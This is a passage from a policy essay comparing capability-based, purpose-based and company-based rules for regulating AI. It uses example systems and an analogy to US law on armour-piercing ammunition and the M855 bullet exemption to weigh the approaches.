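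The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the whole union, had just over 125 staff in 2025, many of whom did other work, such as promoting AI research. It has begun to use its powers, and in November 2026 Uuk reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Most other governments are further behind. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the public bodies they mapped received their mandates before general-purpose AI existed, and that almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on what they find.

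### Capability for developers, purpose for deployers

A legislature can use both rules if it applies them to different firms. A model's measured capability would determine its developer's duties, such as testing it, protecting it from theft and reporting incidents, while a deployer's duties would depend on what it uses the system for. Colorado's new law already covers businesses that use AI in important decisions, and California's covers developers of models trained with a great deal of compute, so combining the two rules needs no new legal ideas.

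| System | Developer's duties | Deployer's duties | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | None | The employer checks for bias, tells applicants and explains rejections | Employers may lack the information to do this |
| Chatbot that excludes medical use | Apply if the underlying model has a dangerous ability | A clinic that uses it on patients follows medical rules | Patients who ask for a diagnosis at home |
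| Protein-design model | Apply only if somebody tests it | Few for a research laboratory | Anyone who downloads it to do harm |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | One set of duties for the shared model | Depend on each customer's use | People who get past Fable's safeguards |

The combination works well for Fable and Mythos. Anthropic would test and protect the underlying model once, whatever it called the two products. A bank that used Fable to decide on loans would owe borrowers an explanation, and a security firm with Mythos would have to control which employees could use it.

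Someone would still have to check the customers. Anthropic currently decides who gets Mythos. R&D World reported that the company worked with the US government to develop the previous version's invitation-only programme for life scientists. A law could set the criteria and let rejected applicants appeal, which would help independent researchers whom a company has little commercial reason to vet.

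With the CV tool, the combination puts the duties on the employer, the firm that knows least about how the tool works. If 500 employers buy the same program, each must test it for the same bias, although the developer could do most of that work once. Employers can check whether the tool treats their own applicants fairly, but they can't repair it. A legislature should therefore not separate the two triggers completely, and should keep some purpose-based duties on any developer that sells a product for hiring, as the EU does.

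No firm is responsible when a patient types symptoms into the chatbot at home, which is the most common way people use a chatbot for medicine. The patient is not a deployer under the AI Act, which leaves out personal, non-professional use. The developer has excluded medical use, and its capability duties concern attacks, not bad advice. More paperwork can't close this gap, but officials could close it by checking how the chatbot responds when somebody asks for a diagnosis, and holding the developer to its exclusion if the chatbot gives one.

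The protein model goes unregulated unless a regulator can find it. The chain of steps that Wang and colleagues want to regulate includes another point where governments could act. Most people who want to turn a design into a protein must first order DNA, and governments could require the companies that make it to screen orders and customers. That would stop some attackers without classifying the model, but it would not stop a laboratory that can make its own DNA.

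### Capability with an exemption for purpose

American gun law also combines capability with intended use. In 1986, after reports that some handgun bullets could pierce police vests, Congress prohibited companies from making or importing armour-piercing ammunition, except for government use, export and authorised testing. The definition in 18 U.S.C. 921(a)(17) covers a bullet or bullet core that "may be used in a handgun" and consists entirely of hard metals such as steel, brass or tungsten alloy, as well as some heavily jacketed handgun bullets. It exempts any bullet that the Attorney General finds is "primarily intended to be used for sporting purposes".

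The metal is only a proxy for the ability to pierce a vest. Congress avoided a direct penetration test because ordinary hunting-rifle bullets go through soft body armour too. The words "may be used in a handgun" make the rule depend on a capability that a bullet can acquire without being changed.

In 1986, ATF exempted the steel-tipped bullet in the military's M855 rifle cartridge, which target shooters then fired from rifles. Manufacturers later began selling large numbers of AR-15-style pistols that fire the same cartridge. In February 2015, ATF proposed to judge bullets mainly by which handguns could fire them instead of by what shooters used them for. A bullet above .22 calibre would qualify for an exemption only if the handguns readily available for its cartridge were single-shot models. A .22-calibre bullet would have to weigh 40 grains or less and be part of a rimfire cartridge. The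 M855 bullet weighs 62 grains and would have lost its exemption.

Opponents made a good argument from the statute's text that a bullet with a steel tip and a lead body does not have a core made "entirely" of hard metal. The executive director of the Fraternal Order of Police, the largest American police organisation, said the round had not historically been a problem for officers. More than half the members of the House of Representatives signed a letter against the plan. On 10 March, less than a month after publishing the plan, ATF announced that it would not issue a final version, so the M855 bullet kept its exemption. ATF had received more than 80,000 comments, most of them critical.

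ATF had a sensible reason to reconsider the exemption, since the guns had changed. But millions of people had bought the ammunition lawfully for decades, and ATF had no evidence that criminals were firing it from pistols at police. An open-ended exemption becomes harder to withdraw each year. Congress could have made each exemption expire after, say, five years and required the manufacturer to reapply with evidence of how people used the bullet.

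An AI law on this pattern would regulate any model with a dangerous ability but exempt approved beneficial uses, such as vaccine research or finding software flaws in order to fix them. For the protein model, a legislature could exempt laboratories that register and control who has access. It should not exempt the model itself, because the exemption would then cover every copy, including any held by someone with a different purpose. Mythos is easier to handle because Anthropic keeps it on servers it controls and can withdraw a customer's access. Review dates matter more for AI than for ammunition, because outside developers can add new tools to a model in weeks.

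### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that the rules for the most serious risks should apply to companies that develop frontier AI, not to particular models or uses. The law might cover a company that spent more than a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year.

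A company-based rule avoids several problems with compute thresholds. It would count spending on experiments and training data, which a measure of a single training run leaves out. Smaller firms would know they were exempt without testing anything. The duties could also cover what a company does before it sells a product, such as how it protects its models and how its own staff use them.

A threshold based on research spending would be easier to audit than a capability test, since companies already track their spending. It would also be hard to avoid, because a frontier developer can't cut its research budget below the threshold without falling behind. A developer could try to split the spending among affiliates, so the rule would have to count a corporate group as one company. California's SB 53 already partly follows this approach, since its heaviest duties depend on the developer's revenue.

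But spending is also a proxy. A large company could spend $1 billion on advertising software that poses none of these risks, while a small one could distil a dangerous model from somebody else's. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law can address the first problem by adding conditions about the kind of AI a company develops. That brings back some of the difficulty of defining a frontier model, but it is less severe because officials would classify a handful of companies instead of hundreds of models.

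Under a company-based rule, Anthropic would owe the same duties for Fable, Mythos and any unreleased models. The chatbot's developer would be covered if it was large enough. The laboratory with the protein model and the seller of the CV tool would not be covered, so a legislature that worried about them would still need one rule for dangerous biology and another for hiring.
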